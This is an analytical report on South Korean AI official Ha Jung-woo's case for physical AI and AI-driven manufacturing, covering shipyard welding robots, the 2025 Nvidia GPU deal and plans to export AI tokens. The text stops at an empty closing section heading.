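# Ha Jung-woo on physical AI and the AI transformation of Korean manufacturing

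## Who Ha Jung-woo is and what "physical AI" means

Ha Jung-woo is a South Korean AI researcher turned official. Since August 2026 he has been standing vice chair of the Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (the Council), which sets the direction of the country's AI policy. He argues that South Korea can lead in physical AI, meaning AI that perceives the physical world and acts in it through robots, vehicles or factory equipment. In a 3 November 2025 interview in The Asia Business Daily's *Ha Jungwoo* (2025), he said such AI "requires locations with highly advanced factories and manufacturing systems", which he thinks Korea has.

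### From Naver to the Council

Ha earned all three of his degrees in computer science at Seoul National University and spent nine years in the AI division of Naver, the Korean internet company. There he led the development and commercial launch of its Korean large language model (LLM), the kind of text-trained system behind chatbots. His last private-sector post was head of Naver Cloud's AI Innovation Center. The Korea Times (2025) called him a vocal advocate of AI sovereignty. Sovereign AI here means a country's ability to build and run the AI it depends on, or to choose on its own terms which parts to get from partners. Ha supports working with partners as well as building at home. A week before he entered government, he wrote that domestic efforts alone would not make Korea an AI power and that it should lead a coalition of middle powers worried about technological dependence.

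President Lee Jae Myung appointed Ha on 15 June 2025 as the country's first senior presidential secretary for AI and future planning, a staff job reporting to the chief of staff for policy. According to Digital Today, the secretary designed the national AI strategy and the Ministry of Science and ICT carried it out. In December 2025, an interviewer for The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Aims for Standalone Global No. 3* asked Ha who would get the 13,000 GPUs that the government had bought (GPUs are the chips on which developers train and run most large AI models). Ha said that the science ministry was working out the recipients and their shares, and that it would not be appropriate for the government to intervene in companies' own purchases. The secretary also chaired the council of chief AI officers, a body of vice ministers from across the government, according to 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획*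 (2026), the government's AI action plan.

He left after ten months. Lee accepted his resignation on 28 April 2026, and the next day the ruling Democratic Party presented him as its candidate for a parliamentary by-election in Busan. A cloud-industry official told Digital Today that the decision was "extremely bewildering", with the national foundation model project and the National AI Computing Center unfinished. The Korea Times (2026) reported that Ha lost to the independent Han Dong-hoon by 1,382 votes, with 41.26 percent to Han's 42.96 percent.

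The Council's vice chair, Im Mun-yeong, had also left to run for parliament, so for four months Bae Kyung-hoon, the deputy prime minister and science minister, did much of the work of steering AI policy. Bae used to head LG's AI research institute. The presidential office filled the vacancies on 30 August 2026, naming Ha to the Council and Lee Hae-min as AI secretary. Lee was a lawmaker from the smaller Rebuilding Korea Party and had spent years at Google.

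Ha's new post is minister-level, according to The Korea Times' *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*. It may not carry a minister's power, however. The president chairs the Council. According to the law firm Shin & Kim's *'AI 컨트롤타워' 국가인공지능전략위원회 구성 본격화* (2025), a presidential decree of September 2025 authorised the Council to deliberate and decide on long-term strategy, coordination between ministries and checks on their performance. The Council has up to 50 members and three vice chairs, and only the civilian vice chair works full-time.

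Financial News' *AI policy shifts from strategy to execution* (2026) lists the tools Ha said on his first day that he would use. The Council grades each ministry's AI policy, and from 2026 the grade counts in the ministry's performance review. It also examines how necessary each AI policy is while ministries plan their budgets. Between these annual reviews, Ha intends to settle disputes through the council of chief AI officers, though under the February 2026 action plan the AI secretary, the post he gave up, heads that body. He described the Council's work as coordination, mediation, advice and technical support.

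That list does not include spending. According to 장's *[종합] "李 정부 AI 라인 공백 끝났다"…배경훈·하정우·이해민 '3각축' 재가동 기대* (2026), Bae's ministry runs the big projects, including the national AI models, the GPU purchases and the computing centre, while Lee Hae-min coordinates between ministries. The presidential office also created a separate adviser's post for the three mega-projects, the government's June 2026 investment programme in semiconductors, physical AI and AI data centres. 장 saw a risk that several bodies would review the same project. Ha had earlier called instead for a dedicated AI ministry with authority over its own budget, according to the summary of his book *AI War 2.0* in Korea Economic Daily's *AI Chief Secretary Ha Jung-woo stresses in his book*.

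The Council's first year also suggests that its influence is indirect. Its anniversary report, which Financial News' *Supporting South Korea's Leap as an Indispensable Global AI Power* (2026) covered, consists largely of strategies it helped ministries write, including Manufacturing AI 2030. So when Ha says Korean factories will do something, that is good evidence of where policy is heading, but a ministry or company has to provide the money.

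### A robot that meets a different gap each time

Definitions of physical AI vary slightly. The Korean government defines it as AI that judges for itself and moves robots and equipment, as 성 reported in *정부, 중소 스마트공장에 '피지컬 AI' 심는다…특화 지원 프로그램 신설* (2026). The Asia Business Daily's definition goes further, with machines performing tasks "without human instructions", which Korean shipyards have not yet achieved.

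A chatbot takes in text and produces text, whereas physical AI takes in readings from cameras and other sensors, along with changes in its surroundings, and produces movement. 홍 (2026) drew this contrast in *피지컬AI 생태계 및 새로운 성장기회 전망*, a slide deck for the consultancy Samil PwC. If a chatbot errs, someone reads a wrong sentence, but an error in physical AI can lead to a cracked seam or an injured worker. The machine also has to respond while the work is still going on.

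Physical AI also differs from ordinary factory automation, though both involve robots. In a car plant, for example, each part arrives at a welding robot in the same place, a clamp called a jig holds it there, and the robot follows coordinates that an engineer entered in advance. The robot is fast and accurate because nothing changes, and it needs no AI, but it cannot detect when something is wrong. According to Samil PwC's *지능형 로봇이 바꾸는 산업현장* (2026), conventional automation took over repetitive work but left checking and judgement to people.

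Almost none of those conditions hold in a shipyard. *피지컬 AI, 너 내 동료가 돼라…HD현대가 그리는 미래 조선소* (류, 2026) describes how HD Hyundai, the Korean shipbuilding group, is trying to automate welding there. Yards build many kinds of ship in small numbers. The steel blocks are tens of metres long and weigh hundreds of tonnes, so the robot has to travel to the work, sometimes into cramped spaces under the hull. Wind, rain, dust and temperature vary. Above all, the gap between two plates differs from one joint to the next, so a welding path that suits one gap will spoil the weld at another.

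HD Hyundai chose welding as its first use of physical AI partly because it is hard to find enough welders. A single ship contains tens of thousands of metres of weld, a skilled welder takes years to train, and too few people want the job. Song Young-hoon, an executive at the group's robot maker, HD Hyundai Robotics, divides a good welder's work into perceiving, judging and acting. For a machine, it helps to split judging into predicting what the metal will do and planning how to respond.

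The robot first uses two- and three-dimensional vision sensors to measure the shape and position of the workpiece in real time. To train it to do this, engineers need images and scans of a great many joints, including rusty, badly lit and smoke-covered ones, each marked with the true seam line and gap width.

The next step is to predict whether the plates will fuse properly or the arc will burn through at a given gap, current and speed. The training data has to pair the settings of past welds with their inspection results, and failures matter as much as successes. Pictures don't help with this. If a yard has kept thirty years of inspection certificates but never logged the currents and speeds behind them, its records are much less useful than it may think.

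The robot then plans its work. HD Hyundai's machines generate a welding path from the sensor data and choose the order and conditions of the work. This reduces "teaching", the trade's word for entering coordinates by hand for every job. Planning draws on design drawings, the geometry of the robot's arm and recordings of experts at work. It can also draw on practice in a digital twin, a computer simulation of a real factory or machine that engineers use to test changes before making them. A robot can try a path thousands of times in a digital twin without wasting steel, but molten metal is hard to simulate well and the results still need checking on real joints.

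The last step is movement and correction. A human welder listens to the arc and adjusts the torch by ear. HD Hyundai expects its robots to do this later, using sound, current and voltage to adjust their own settings as they weld. Training them requires synchronised recordings of sensor readings and torch movements. Each correction changes the joint, and the sensors read it again to guide the next correction.

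Much of what such a robot has to learn is tacit knowledge, meaning skills that experienced workers have but have not written down, such as how a welder adjusts to an uneven gap. Companies can capture this knowledge only by recording skilled people while they work. HD Hyundai says it wants the data its robots collect to turn individual know-how into a company asset.

At the group's yard in Ulsan, workers already run two or three robots at once from a tablet instead of crawling into tight spaces themselves. They step in when something goes wrong or the settings need changing. One small robot welds about four times as much in a day as a person can. These are the company's own figures. Its best-known quality figure, a defect rate below 1 percent, is a target for panel welding, where the robot benefits from repeating the same position and conditions. That work is closer to the car plant's than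 to welding the uneven gap. Song adds that to go into production, a robot must not only succeed in a demonstration but also be fast, easy to use and tough enough to survive heat and dust. HD Hyundai expects "conditional autonomy", with people on hand, for the foreseeable future.

### AX, foundation models and two kinds of "AI factory"

Korean policy papers usually discuss physical AI together with AX, short for AI transformation. AX means rebuilding a firm's or an industry's operations around AI, and manufacturing AX applies this to factories. AX is broader than physical AI because it includes software that doesn't move anything, such as a program that forecasts when a pump will fail. The government's approach to manufacturing AX combines factory data, foundation models, robots and the infrastructure of regional industrial parks, as 류 (2026) reported in *[대한민국 3대 메가프로젝트]새만금·대경권 양대 축으로 AI로봇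 글로벌 3강으로 키운다*.

A foundation model, such as an LLM, is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Developers hope to build a similar model for robots, which would learn from many machines how objects look, move and resist. A shipyard could then adapt it to its own seams with far fewer examples than training from scratch would need. The internet already held enormous amounts of text for training LLMs, but nobody has a comparable store of recorded robot movements, so someone has to produce most of that data in real workplaces or in simulation. Yann LeCun, the Turing Award winner who founded the company AMI Labs, told reporters in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that today's LLMs alone would not yield AI that understands the physical world and acts in it (박, 2026, *韓제조업 데이터는 보물, 기다리면 늦어"…AI 석학들의 피지컬AI 제언*).

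"AI factory" is the most confusing of these terms because Korean coverage uses it for two different things. Nvidia, the American chip company, means a data centre that trains and runs AI models, called here an "AI factory (data centre)". It produces computation and is naturally measured in GPUs. The 260,000 GPUs that Nvidia agreed in October 2025 to supply to Korea are for AI factories in this sense. The Korean industry ministry means a manufacturing plant that uses AI in production, called here an "AI-equipped plant". 박 writes that the ministry plans 500 "AI factories" by 2030. These are plants that make products such as cars or ship parts, and some may contain hardly any GPUs, so a country could buy many GPUs without changing its production lines.

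### The industrial base

Ha's case starts from what Korea already makes. At the October 2026 event, he listed memory chips, cars, ships and batteries, along with the process know-how and tacit knowledge that engineers have built up over decades. LeCun, at the same event, also named ships and cars as Korean strengths. Ha's December 2025 list was longer and included power infrastructure, data centres, cloud services, home-grown LLMs and industrial robots. Korea had 1,012 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2023, according to the International Federation of Robotics, more than any other country and about six times the world average. However, most of them serve electronics and car makers, whose production lines suit fixed, pre-programmed machines. The figure shows that Korean manufacturers know how to buy, install and maintain robots, but it is much weaker evidence that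 they can get a robot to handle an uneven gap in a ship's hull.

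## The argument, premise by premise

Ha's case for AI in factories is newer than his case for sovereign AI. *AI War 2.0*, which he wrote with Han Sang-ki, the chief executive of TechFrontier, came out on 30 June 2025, two weeks after Ha was appointed AI secretary. Librairie Coréenne reproduces the book's table of contents, which covers data centres, chips, researchers and defence but has no heading that mentions manufacturing, robots or physical AI. Korea Economic Daily highlighted proposals including 500,000 advanced AI chips by 2030 and a national superintelligence institute.

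By November 2025 Ha was talking mainly about factories, and over the following year he built an argument with five premises. AI is moving into factories. Korea is good at both factories and software. Its factories hold data that nobody can collect from the internet. AI can therefore make Korean manufacturing competitive with China's again. Korea has to keep the profits, which means selling AI abroad and not just renting out data centres.

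### AI is moving into factories

On 3 November 2025, days after Nvidia agreed to supply GPUs to Korea, Ha told the broadcaster JTBC that AI was moving from the online world into the physical world and would spread through factories. According to The Asia Business Daily, he added that Nvidia had been preparing for physical AI for two years, needed a return on that investment and saw Korea as a promising place to get one.

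Yann LeCun's remarks in Seoul on 12 October 2026, at an event where Ha also spoke, cast doubt on the timing. *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026) reports that he contrasted AI that proves theorems with robots that struggle with chores a ten-year-old can do untrained. He explained that LLMs learn to predict the next word, which works well for code and mathematics because their sequences are fairly predictable, but most of what happens in the physical world is much less predictable.

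He wants developers to build "world models" instead. A world model predicts how a possible action would change the present state of things. A welding robot could use one to judge a weld before striking the arc. *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026) quotes him asking how else anyone could make sure that a system will act safely or finish its task.

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, develops world models, so he has an interest in saying that LLMs are not enough. But others see a similar gap. *한중 피지컬 AI협력 시동* (박, 2026) reports on a forum that the Chinese embassy held in Seoul on 3 November 2026. Korean and Chinese specialists there said that robots still needed finer manipulation, the ability to cope with varied surroundings, and better training data and hardware. Two days after LeCun spoke, his colleague Quentin Garrido presented research in which robots succeeded at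 70 percent of their tasks, according to *얀 르쿤의 AMI랩스, 로봇에 '미래 예측 능력' 심는다* (김, 2026). That rate is respectable in a laboratory but too low for most production lines.

LeCun broadly agrees with Ha's direction. He expects physical AI to have a large effect on shipbuilding and cars, and he sees a role for Korea in developing it. But Ha has a deadline. In September 2026 he called the years to 2030 the "golden time" for AI competition, and nobody knows whether the breakthrough LeCun is waiting for will come by then.

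Korea could also host physical AI without leading in it, because the company that develops a factory robot's software can be anywhere. Ha said that Nvidia would use Korea as a starting point, but that would be equally true if Korea were simply Nvidia's first big customer. To lead, Korea needs something that foreign developers can't easily get elsewhere.

### Korea has both factories and software

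Ha said in the JTBC interview that, according to Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, the United States is very strong in software but short of manufacturing plants, Germany has excellent factories but somewhat weaker software, and Korea is competitive in both.

This is weak evidence, because Huang had just agreed to a very large sale to Korea, Ha was repeating a private remark, and neither gave a measurement. Ha was more cautious five weeks later. In The Asia Business Daily's December 2025 interview, he ranked the United States first in AI and China second, with Korea, the United Kingdom, France, Canada and Singapore competing for third.

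The comparison also leaves out China, which has both strong factories and strong software by Ha's own account. He ranks it second in AI, and he told JTBC that its progress in manufacturing was causing concern in Korea. Japan, a major maker of industrial robots, is missing too. Korea may well be better balanced than the United States or Germany, but that doesn't make it the only country with both strengths, or the strongest one.

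Ha replied in December 2025 that Korea doesn't have to beat China everywhere. Suppose Chinese AI scores 100 points and costs 100 won, he said, while Korean AI scores 90 points and costs 110 to 120 won. A buyer would then pay 22 to 33 percent more for each point of performance. Ha thinks many middle powers would accept this, because AI affects their security and they want a supplier they can trust. In a passage that Librairie Coréenne reprints, *AI War 2.0* describes China as probably the only country whose government can access company data at any time. For that reason, a foreign shipyard that also builds naval vessels might not want Chinese robots scanning its hulls.

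Ha made up those prices as an illustration, so they aren't evidence of how much a real buyer would pay for trust. A commercial yard with thin margins may not pay extra for national security unless its government requires it to. Distrust of China helps American, German and Japanese suppliers as much as Korean ones.

Zhang Byoung-tak, a professor who founded the robotics company Tommoro Robotics, makes a narrower proposal. He argues that Korea should specialise in robots designed for manufacturing to overcome American and Chinese dominance, according to 진 (2026), in *"한국형 제조특화 로봇이 美·中 패권 뚫을 무기...피지컬 GPT 선도해야"*. He would profit if Korea took this advice, but following it would be less demanding than meeting the standard Huang's comparison implies. Korea would need to be very good at combining manufacturing with software, but would not need to match the world's best in both.

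### Factory know-how is data that rivals cannot scrape

By July 2026 Ha was putting more weight on data. On 18 July he named memory chips and manufacturers' data as Korea's strengths against the big technology companies, as 조 (2026) reported in *하정우 "AI, 핵무기처럼 전략자산화"*. By October he also counted engineers' tacit knowledge among these strengths.

The reasoning is sound but incomplete. LLM developers have trained their models on much the same public text, so it gives none of them much of an advantage. Web crawlers can't collect manufacturing data such as the settings a welder in Ulsan chose for a bad joint.

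However, HD Hyundai and its competitors own those settings, not "Korea", and they have reasons not to share them. Sungwon Ahn, who heads AI research at the Software Policy Research Institute, said in The Asia Business Daily's *Sungwon Ahn, Head of AI Research* that each company collects and holds data differently, which makes it hard to set a common standard. He pointed to earlier attempts to standardise data at two Korean hospitals, where formats differed and sharing would have exposed trade secrets as well as patients' details. Shipbuilders face a similar risk, since a rival could use a yard's defect rates and welding times to work out how low that yard can bid.

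Much of the know-how isn't data yet. Lee Jun-ho, the chief operating officer of the data company CrowdWorks, said that skilled shipyard workers' knowledge is hard even to put into words, as Shin (2026) reported in *Even Shipyards' 'Tacit Knowledge' Is Being Digitized… Targeting Physical AI in Manufacturing*. CrowdWorks earns money by turning such knowledge into data, so Lee has a financial interest in how much of that work there is. But on 2 September 2026 Ha also listed digitising workers' experience and tacit knowledge among the tasks ahead.

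Even good records can be hard to combine. If one yard logs the welding current ten times a second and another keeps only an average for each seam, a model can learn how a welder reacts to a widening gap from the first yard's data but not from the second's, because the average hides the reaction. Robots also differ, and Ahn described discussions about standards that would let one program control robots with different numbers of joints. The law is another obstacle, since video of a welder's hands is also video of an employee. In *Ecosystem Over Technology...Urgent Need for Regulatory Reform in Physical AI*, published by The Asia Business Daily in August 2026, experts said that barriers to data collection and rules on personal information were holding the field back.

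At the October event, Anthony Annunziata of the AI Alliance presented one remedy, Project Tapestry, which 박 described as a way for companies and countries to develop a joint model without giving up ownership of their data. The project, whose chief science adviser is LeCun, uses federated learning. In the usual form of this method, each company trains a copy of the model on its own premises and sends back only the changes to the model's internal numbers, so the weld records never leave the yard. A coordinator combines the changes and sends out an improved copy. This method would ease the ownership problem, but it can't recover a current that nobody logged, and the companies would still need to agree on formats. The science ministry said in July 2026 that the state would help gather training data (박, 2026, *과기정통부 "피지컬AI 수출하는 나라로"...3년 내 집중육성*).

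China is also a problem for this premise because its companies can't scrape data from Korean factories but have plenty of factories of their own. If *AI War 2.0* is right that Beijing can reach company data whenever it wants, China may be able to pool its factory data faster than Korea can. That claim makes Korea look like the more trustworthy supplier, but it also makes Korea's data advantage look smaller. Six experts whom 진 (2026) interviewed for *전문가 6인이 쓴 K-피지컬 AI 성적표…"정책 방향은 'A', 실행은 빠르게"* said Korea could join the top three in physical AI if it gathers its factory data and uses it to build specialised industrial robots.

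### AI can restore competitiveness against Chinese manufacturing

Ha told JTBC that China's progress had raised many concerns about Korea's competitiveness, and that AI transformation (AX) could turn this into new growth. That growth would be Korea's gain in the "win-win" with Nvidia, which would get its showcase.

But AX would have to help Korea more than it helps China. Suppose a Korean part costs 120 won to make and its Chinese equivalent 100. If AI cuts both costs by a fifth, they fall to 96 and 80 won, and the Chinese part is still a sixth cheaper. To match the Chinese cost of 80 won, the Korean factory would have to cut its own by a third. Better quality or faster delivery could make up some of the difference, but Chinese factories can use AI to improve those too.

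So a lot depends on speed, where Ha has conceded a weakness. At the Council's anniversary event on 8 September 2026, he said Korean AI chip companies needed to commercialise their products faster and industry needed to adopt AI faster (안, 2026, *하정우 "2030년까지 AI 골든타임…정책 연속성·실행력 중요"*). The six experts agreed, giving the direction of policy an A but calling for quicker execution.

He has suggested two ways to speed things up. In December 2025 he said it was more realistic for specialists in cars and shipbuilding to learn AI than for Korea to train tens of thousands more pure AI specialists. On 6 October 2026, when asked what would happen to the industry once state support shrank, he proposed that public bodies be the first buyers of Korean AI products, so that companies have working examples to show private and foreign customers (김, 2026, *하정우 부위원장 "AI 모델만 잘해선 3강 못 간다…생태계 전체 키워야"*). But a ministry's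 purchases of chips and software won't necessarily lead shipyards to adopt welding robots.

A more modest case for AX doesn't depend on outpacing China. A shipyard that can't hire enough welders needs robots whatever its competitors do, and without them it may have to turn down orders. On that view, AX would be worthwhile because it keeps Korean production going, even if it never closes the cost gap.

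### The value must stay in Korea

Ha worked out the last part of his argument in the summer of 2026, before he returned to office. *하정우 전 AI수석 "강력한 AI가 수출 자산…지능수출국 가야"* (Edaily, 2026) reports that he said on 18 July that AI had become a powerful export asset because every factory and industry uses it, and that Korea should become an "intelligence exporter". Three days later, in a lecture to staff of the Jogye Order of Korean Buddhism, he criticised local governments for competing to attract data centres with cheap electricity and land. The Asia Business Daily reported his argument that it matters more who uses the computing power, and for what. If the centres only serve foreign platforms, Korea supplies the electricity, water and land and gets little back.

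Others shared the idea. On 2 July, Yoo Young-sang had called for Korea to become a "token exporter", according to 정 (2026), in *유영상 SK AI위원장 "韓 반도체 넘어 '토큰' 수출국 돼야 AI 3강 가능해"*. Yoo chairs the AI committee of SK, the group that owns the memory-chip maker SK Hynix. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon described AI data centres as "token factories" on 29 July.

Ha gave the fullest version of his argument on 2 September, in his first outside speech as vice chair, which 최 (2026) covered in *하정우, "AI 데이터센터는 토큰 공장"*. A token is the basic unit in which an AI model takes in and produces information, such as a piece of a word. A token factory is a data centre that produces tokens for sale. It uses electricity and water to run GPUs, memory chips and, Ha hopes, Korean-designed AI chips, which run a model that draws on industrial data. The output can be text, code or robot actions. A common way to produce robot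 actions is to divide each joint's range of movement into numbered steps, so that the model can predict the next step much as an LLM predicts the next word. The tokens then travel by fibre-optic cable to a shipyard or car plant abroad, where they control the robots, and the customer pays the Korean supplier.

How much of that payment stays in Korea depends on who owns each stage. If a foreign company rents space in a Korean data centre and brings its own chips and model, Korea earns only rent. If the model is Korean and has learned from Korean welders, Korea is selling the scarcest part. Ha said on 8 September that he did not want a data-centre rental business. He wants the state to help operators with power, land and tax breaks, and in return to require them to use Korean AI chips and servers and contribute to local industry. He also wants the centres built quickly, by 2029, to attract demand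 from abroad.

Ha's idea of sovereign AI leaves room for foreign partners, so Korea doesn't have to make everything itself. On 2 September he extended the idea beyond models that know Korean well to everything from electricity to the use of AI in industry. The definition is workable but loose, because it sets no point at which relying on partners becomes dependence. Reliance on American GPUs, for example, could count as a partnership or as a weakness.

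An August 2026 column in the Electronic Times welcomed the token-factory plan but insisted in its title that a token exporter must be the factory's real owner. Ha also said in July that the big technology companies were working to lower the price per token, as 김 (2026) reported in *하정우 "우리가 가야 할 길은 부가가치가 큰 AIDC"*. Korea would struggle to win a price war against companies that size, so he wants it to sell specialised, high-value tokens for shipbuilding, cars and other manufacturing. This plan depends on factory data, without which Korean tokens have little to set them apart.

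It is also hard to say how far Korea has to go. In November 2026, Lee Seung-hyun, a former government official and adjunct professor at Hanyang University's ERICA campus, warned that nobody can manage what they don't measure. He said China processes 140 trillion AI tokens a day, while Korea doesn't even keep statistics (박, 2026, *AI 토큰 처리량 중국 140조…한국은 통계조차 없어*).

### Controlling a robot from 9,000 kilometres away

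Ha thinks Korea's undersea cables are too weak for this trade and compared them to an unpaved road of one or two lanes. More cables would carry more tokens, but they wouldn't remove the delay caused by distance. In the same speech he called for small and medium-sized data centres beside industrial parks, because robots need their instructions quickly. By that reasoning, a data centre in Korea would be too far away to serve robots in a shipyard on another continent.

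A rough calculation, made for this report and not by Ha, shows how much this matters. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Suppose a robot has a 10-millisecond control loop, so it reads its sensors and corrects its movement 100 times a second. Over a 300 km cable, roughly the distance from Seoul to Ulsan, a signal's round trip takes 3 milliseconds, which leaves 7 for the model to work out a correction. Over 9,000 km the round trip takes 90 milliseconds, so nine loops would pass before the first correction could arrive, even if the model needed no time at all. In that time, a robot arm moving at one metre per second would travel nine centimetres. Real networks are slower, and better chips can't reduce the delay caused by distance.

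Splitting the work would solve most of the technical problem. Choosing the order of the seams or planning a welding path can take seconds, so a data centre in Korea could do it for a yard anywhere. A computer on or near the robot would make the corrections during the weld. Garrido proposes a similar division, though to improve the robots' abilities rather than to deal with distance. He would combine a world model that predicts the results of actions with a second AI system that decides movements quickly.

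However, the split changes what Korea would be selling. The fast corrections, the part that handles the uneven gap, would run on machines in the customer's country, using its electricity. Korea could still earn money by licensing the model or selling the robot with the software inside, but these exports of software and equipment would need large data centres in Korea only for planning and for training new versions. A customer might also want the planning done locally, so that a broken cable doesn't stop work at the yard.

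Ha may be moving towards selling the whole system. *대전 찾은 하정우, K-문샷·AI 무인공장 전략 구체화* (이, 2026) reports that he discussed in Daejeon on 17 November 2026 how to export AI-run unmanned factory systems. Exporting a factory together with its control system avoids the delay of sending robot actions through a cable, though it looks more like Korea's existing trade in machinery than a new trade in tokens.

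### Building the whole chain or combining strengths

On 6 October 2026 Ha said that good models alone would not make Korea a top-three AI power and that it had to be competitive along the whole chain, from electricity and chips to physical AI. He also warned that relying too much on particular foreign technologies would put supplies at risk. Six days later, at the event with LeCun, he seemed to say something different when he called it virtually impossible for one company or country to develop every capability. He said what mattered was how countries and companies combined their technology, data and research while keeping control of the most important parts.

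In the October speech, Ha changed his emphasis more than his position. The final chapter of *AI War 2.0* already tied sovereign AI to international cooperation, and in December 2025 he returned to his idea of a middle-power coalition, this time as a fallback in case Korea couldn't secure third place alone. The two speeches are also compatible if the aim is bargaining power. On the day of his nomination in August, he said he wanted to make Korea "irreplaceable" in the global AI supply chain, as 김 (2026) reported in *하정우 "AI 3강 넘어 '대체불가 대한민국' 만들 것"*. A country can be irreplaceable without making everything, as long as its partners need what it does make. Korea already has this leverage in memory chips. It will have the same leverage in factory data only if companies record what their workers know and agree on terms for sharing it.

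## The partnerships announced around APEC 2025

Nvidia made the largest foreign commitment supporting Ha's argument on 31 October 2025, when it announced that Korea would add more than 260,000 Nvidia GPUs. The same day, President Lee met Nvidia's Jensen Huang and the heads of Samsung Electronics, SK Group, Hyundai Motor Group and Naver in Gyeongju, the Korean city hosting the summit of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 Pacific Rim economies.

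### How firm the promises were

NVIDIA (2025) listed about 50,000 GPUs each for the government, Samsung, SK and Hyundai, and 60,000 for Naver Cloud. The wording differs by buyer. Samsung "is building" a data centre, SK "is designing" one that can hold its 50,000 chips, and Naver "plans to deploy" its share. The government's share is "over 50,000" in the summary but "up to 50,000" in the main text, starting with 13,000 and growing over several years. Lee had already pledged at least 50,000 GPUs as a presidential candidate, according to Asia Business Daily (2025), so the deal mainly helped the government meet an existing goal.

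The announcement closes with a notice that its forward-looking statements are not guarantees. In a separate release about SK, NVIDIA (2025) also told readers not to take its statements as "a commitment, promise, or legal obligation". Such notices are routine and don't suggest that Nvidia meant to back out, but a buyer needs a purchase contract to hold Nvidia to a number.

The price was also unclear. *How 260,000 Nvidia chips could redefine Korea’s AI ambitions* (Jo, 2025) valued the deal at up to $10 billion and a single AI GPU at up to $70,000, but $10 billion divided by 260,000 chips is only about $38,000 per chip. One reason may be that the deal includes different models. Naver's share, for instance, includes the RTX PRO 6000, which suits graphics and simulation.

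Asia Business Daily's *Government Teams Up with Nvidia to Bring in 260,000 GPUs* reported that Hyundai, Nvidia and the science ministry also signed a memorandum of understanding on physical AI. Such a memorandum states the parties' intentions and doesn't normally oblige anyone to spend money. According to Hyundai Motor Group, Hyundai and Nvidia would invest about $3 billion in a Hyundai centre for applying physical AI, an Nvidia technology centre and new data centres, to support the government's planned national physical AI cluster. This was the closest to Ha's argument of everything signed in Gyeongju.

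### What the chips are for

Samsung planned to use its AI factory (data centre) mainly for making semiconductors. In its release on Samsung, NVIDIA (2025) described one use, correcting the masks that project circuit patterns onto silicon. Light blurs such fine patterns, so engineers distort the mask in advance to make the printed shape come out right. Calculating those distortions for a whole chip takes an enormous amount of computing, which GPUs speed up. Samsung also planned digital twins of its production processes, to raise the share of working chips, and simulations for developing home robots.

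SK Hynix planned to build digital twins of its own plants, starting with about 2,000 GPUs. Its sister company SK Telecom would rent similar computing to other manufacturers, startups and government agencies. The rental service could matter more for the AI transformation of manufacturing than the size of the GPU order, because a small parts maker can't build its own data centre.

Hyundai intended to train and test AI for self-driving cars, robots and its car plants. Naver planned models for particular industries, including shipbuilding, which makes its part of the deal the most relevant to the problem of welding uneven gaps.

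GPUs can speed up robot training in simulation, because a data centre can run thousands of virtual copies of a robot at once and train a model on the movements that succeed. This can make up for some of the missing robot data, though less so for welding, which is hard to simulate.

A year later, most of the factory work that Nvidia presented was still at this preparatory stage. 권 (2026), in *엔비디아 "韓, 피지컬 AI 핵심 역할"…SK·현대차·두산·LG와 AI 팩토리 협력*, reported on an Nvidia event in Seoul on 9 November 2026. Hyundai was testing robot tasks on a virtual production line before installing the robots. SK demonstrated AI software that traces the causes of equipment faults in a simulated plant. LG Electronics was training robots in simulation. Doosan, another Korean industrial group, was developing a robot that polishes car doors, a job that is hard to automate because it requires so much precision. These are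 sensible first steps, but they don't yet show that the deal has helped Korean factories produce more or better goods.

### Amazon, OpenAI and BlackRock

The other big technology announcements concerned data centres more than factories. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, said it would invest more than $5 billion by 2031 in data centres in Incheon and Gyeonggi Province, according to The Korea Times' *AI, chip partnerships shape APEC 2025 outcomes* (2025). This was in addition to a $4 billion data centre in Ulsan that it had announced with SK in June.

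Smart City Korea's *President Lee meets with AWS CEO Matt Garman*, a translated government article, puts the new investment at more than $50 billion. That must be an error, because its headline gives 7 trillion won, which is a little under $5 billion at the article's own rate of about 13 trillion won to $9 billion. The $9 billion was the combined total for seven companies, including AWS. Some of the others promised money for factories, such as Renault's conversion of a line in Busan to electric cars, but those were ordinary industrial investments.

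Lee told Huang that OpenAI and the investment company BlackRock had recently agreed to join a project to make Korea an AI hub for the Asia-Pacific region. He described the hub in terms of infrastructure, technology and investment and did not mention production lines. Korean manufacturers, like any other customers, may one day rent computing from such a hub.

### The claim to third place

Besides calling the Nvidia deal a "win-win", Ha said on 31 October that "Korea now possesses the third-largest AI infrastructure in the world", measured by the number of GPUs, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea to officially launch 'two-track' strategy to develop text-based, physical AI models*. Jo quoted a more careful version, in which Korea was "competing for third place".

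The careful version of the claim is better, because Ha was in effect comparing Korea's future stock of AI GPUs with what other countries had in 2025, and those countries will keep buying too. Korea had about 65,000 at the time, and the additional 260,000 would bring it to 325,000, but deliveries were due to run until 2030. Even with the government's first 13,000, Korea would have had 78,000, less than a quarter of the 325,000 on which the claim was based.

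Third place would also be far behind first. Ha said Huang had told a closed-door meeting that the United States had about 20 million GPUs. Korea's 325,000 would be 1.6 percent of that. Kim Sung-hoon, who heads the Korean AI company Upstage, told Jo approvingly that the 260,000 were comparable to Meta's 300,000, but Meta is a single company, and Korea would divide its chips among the government and four corporate groups. The deal gives Korea enough computing to develop serious models of its own, but the ranking is a poor measure of how close it is to the leaders.

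### From one track to two

The deal affected policy within days. On 2 November a senior science ministry official told the JoongAng Ilbo newspaper that Korea's strategy would expand from its own foundation models to physical AI models. Korea JoongAng Daily called this a "two-track" strategy. Language models were meant to narrow the gap with global technology companies, while the physical AI track would use Korea's manufacturing strength to build models for robots and factories.

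The case for a second track is that physical AI may be cheaper to enter. The head of a Korean physical AI company told the newspaper that the field had no standard way of collecting data yet and that the competition was technical rather than financial. Korea could therefore gain ground if it moved quickly. This is plausible, but it doesn't fit well with a strategy that began with the purchase of 260,000 GPUs, since such a purchase would not decide a competition that isn't mainly about money.

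The two tracks also draw on the same government GPUs. In November 2026, science minister Bae Kyung-hoon said these would support research at companies, universities and institutes, as well as projects such as the national foundation models and "AI for everyone", a public AI service. Some of that research may involve robots, but neither project he named is a manufacturing project. The second track probably depends more on how Hyundai, SK, Samsung and Naver use their own GPUs.

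### What has arrived

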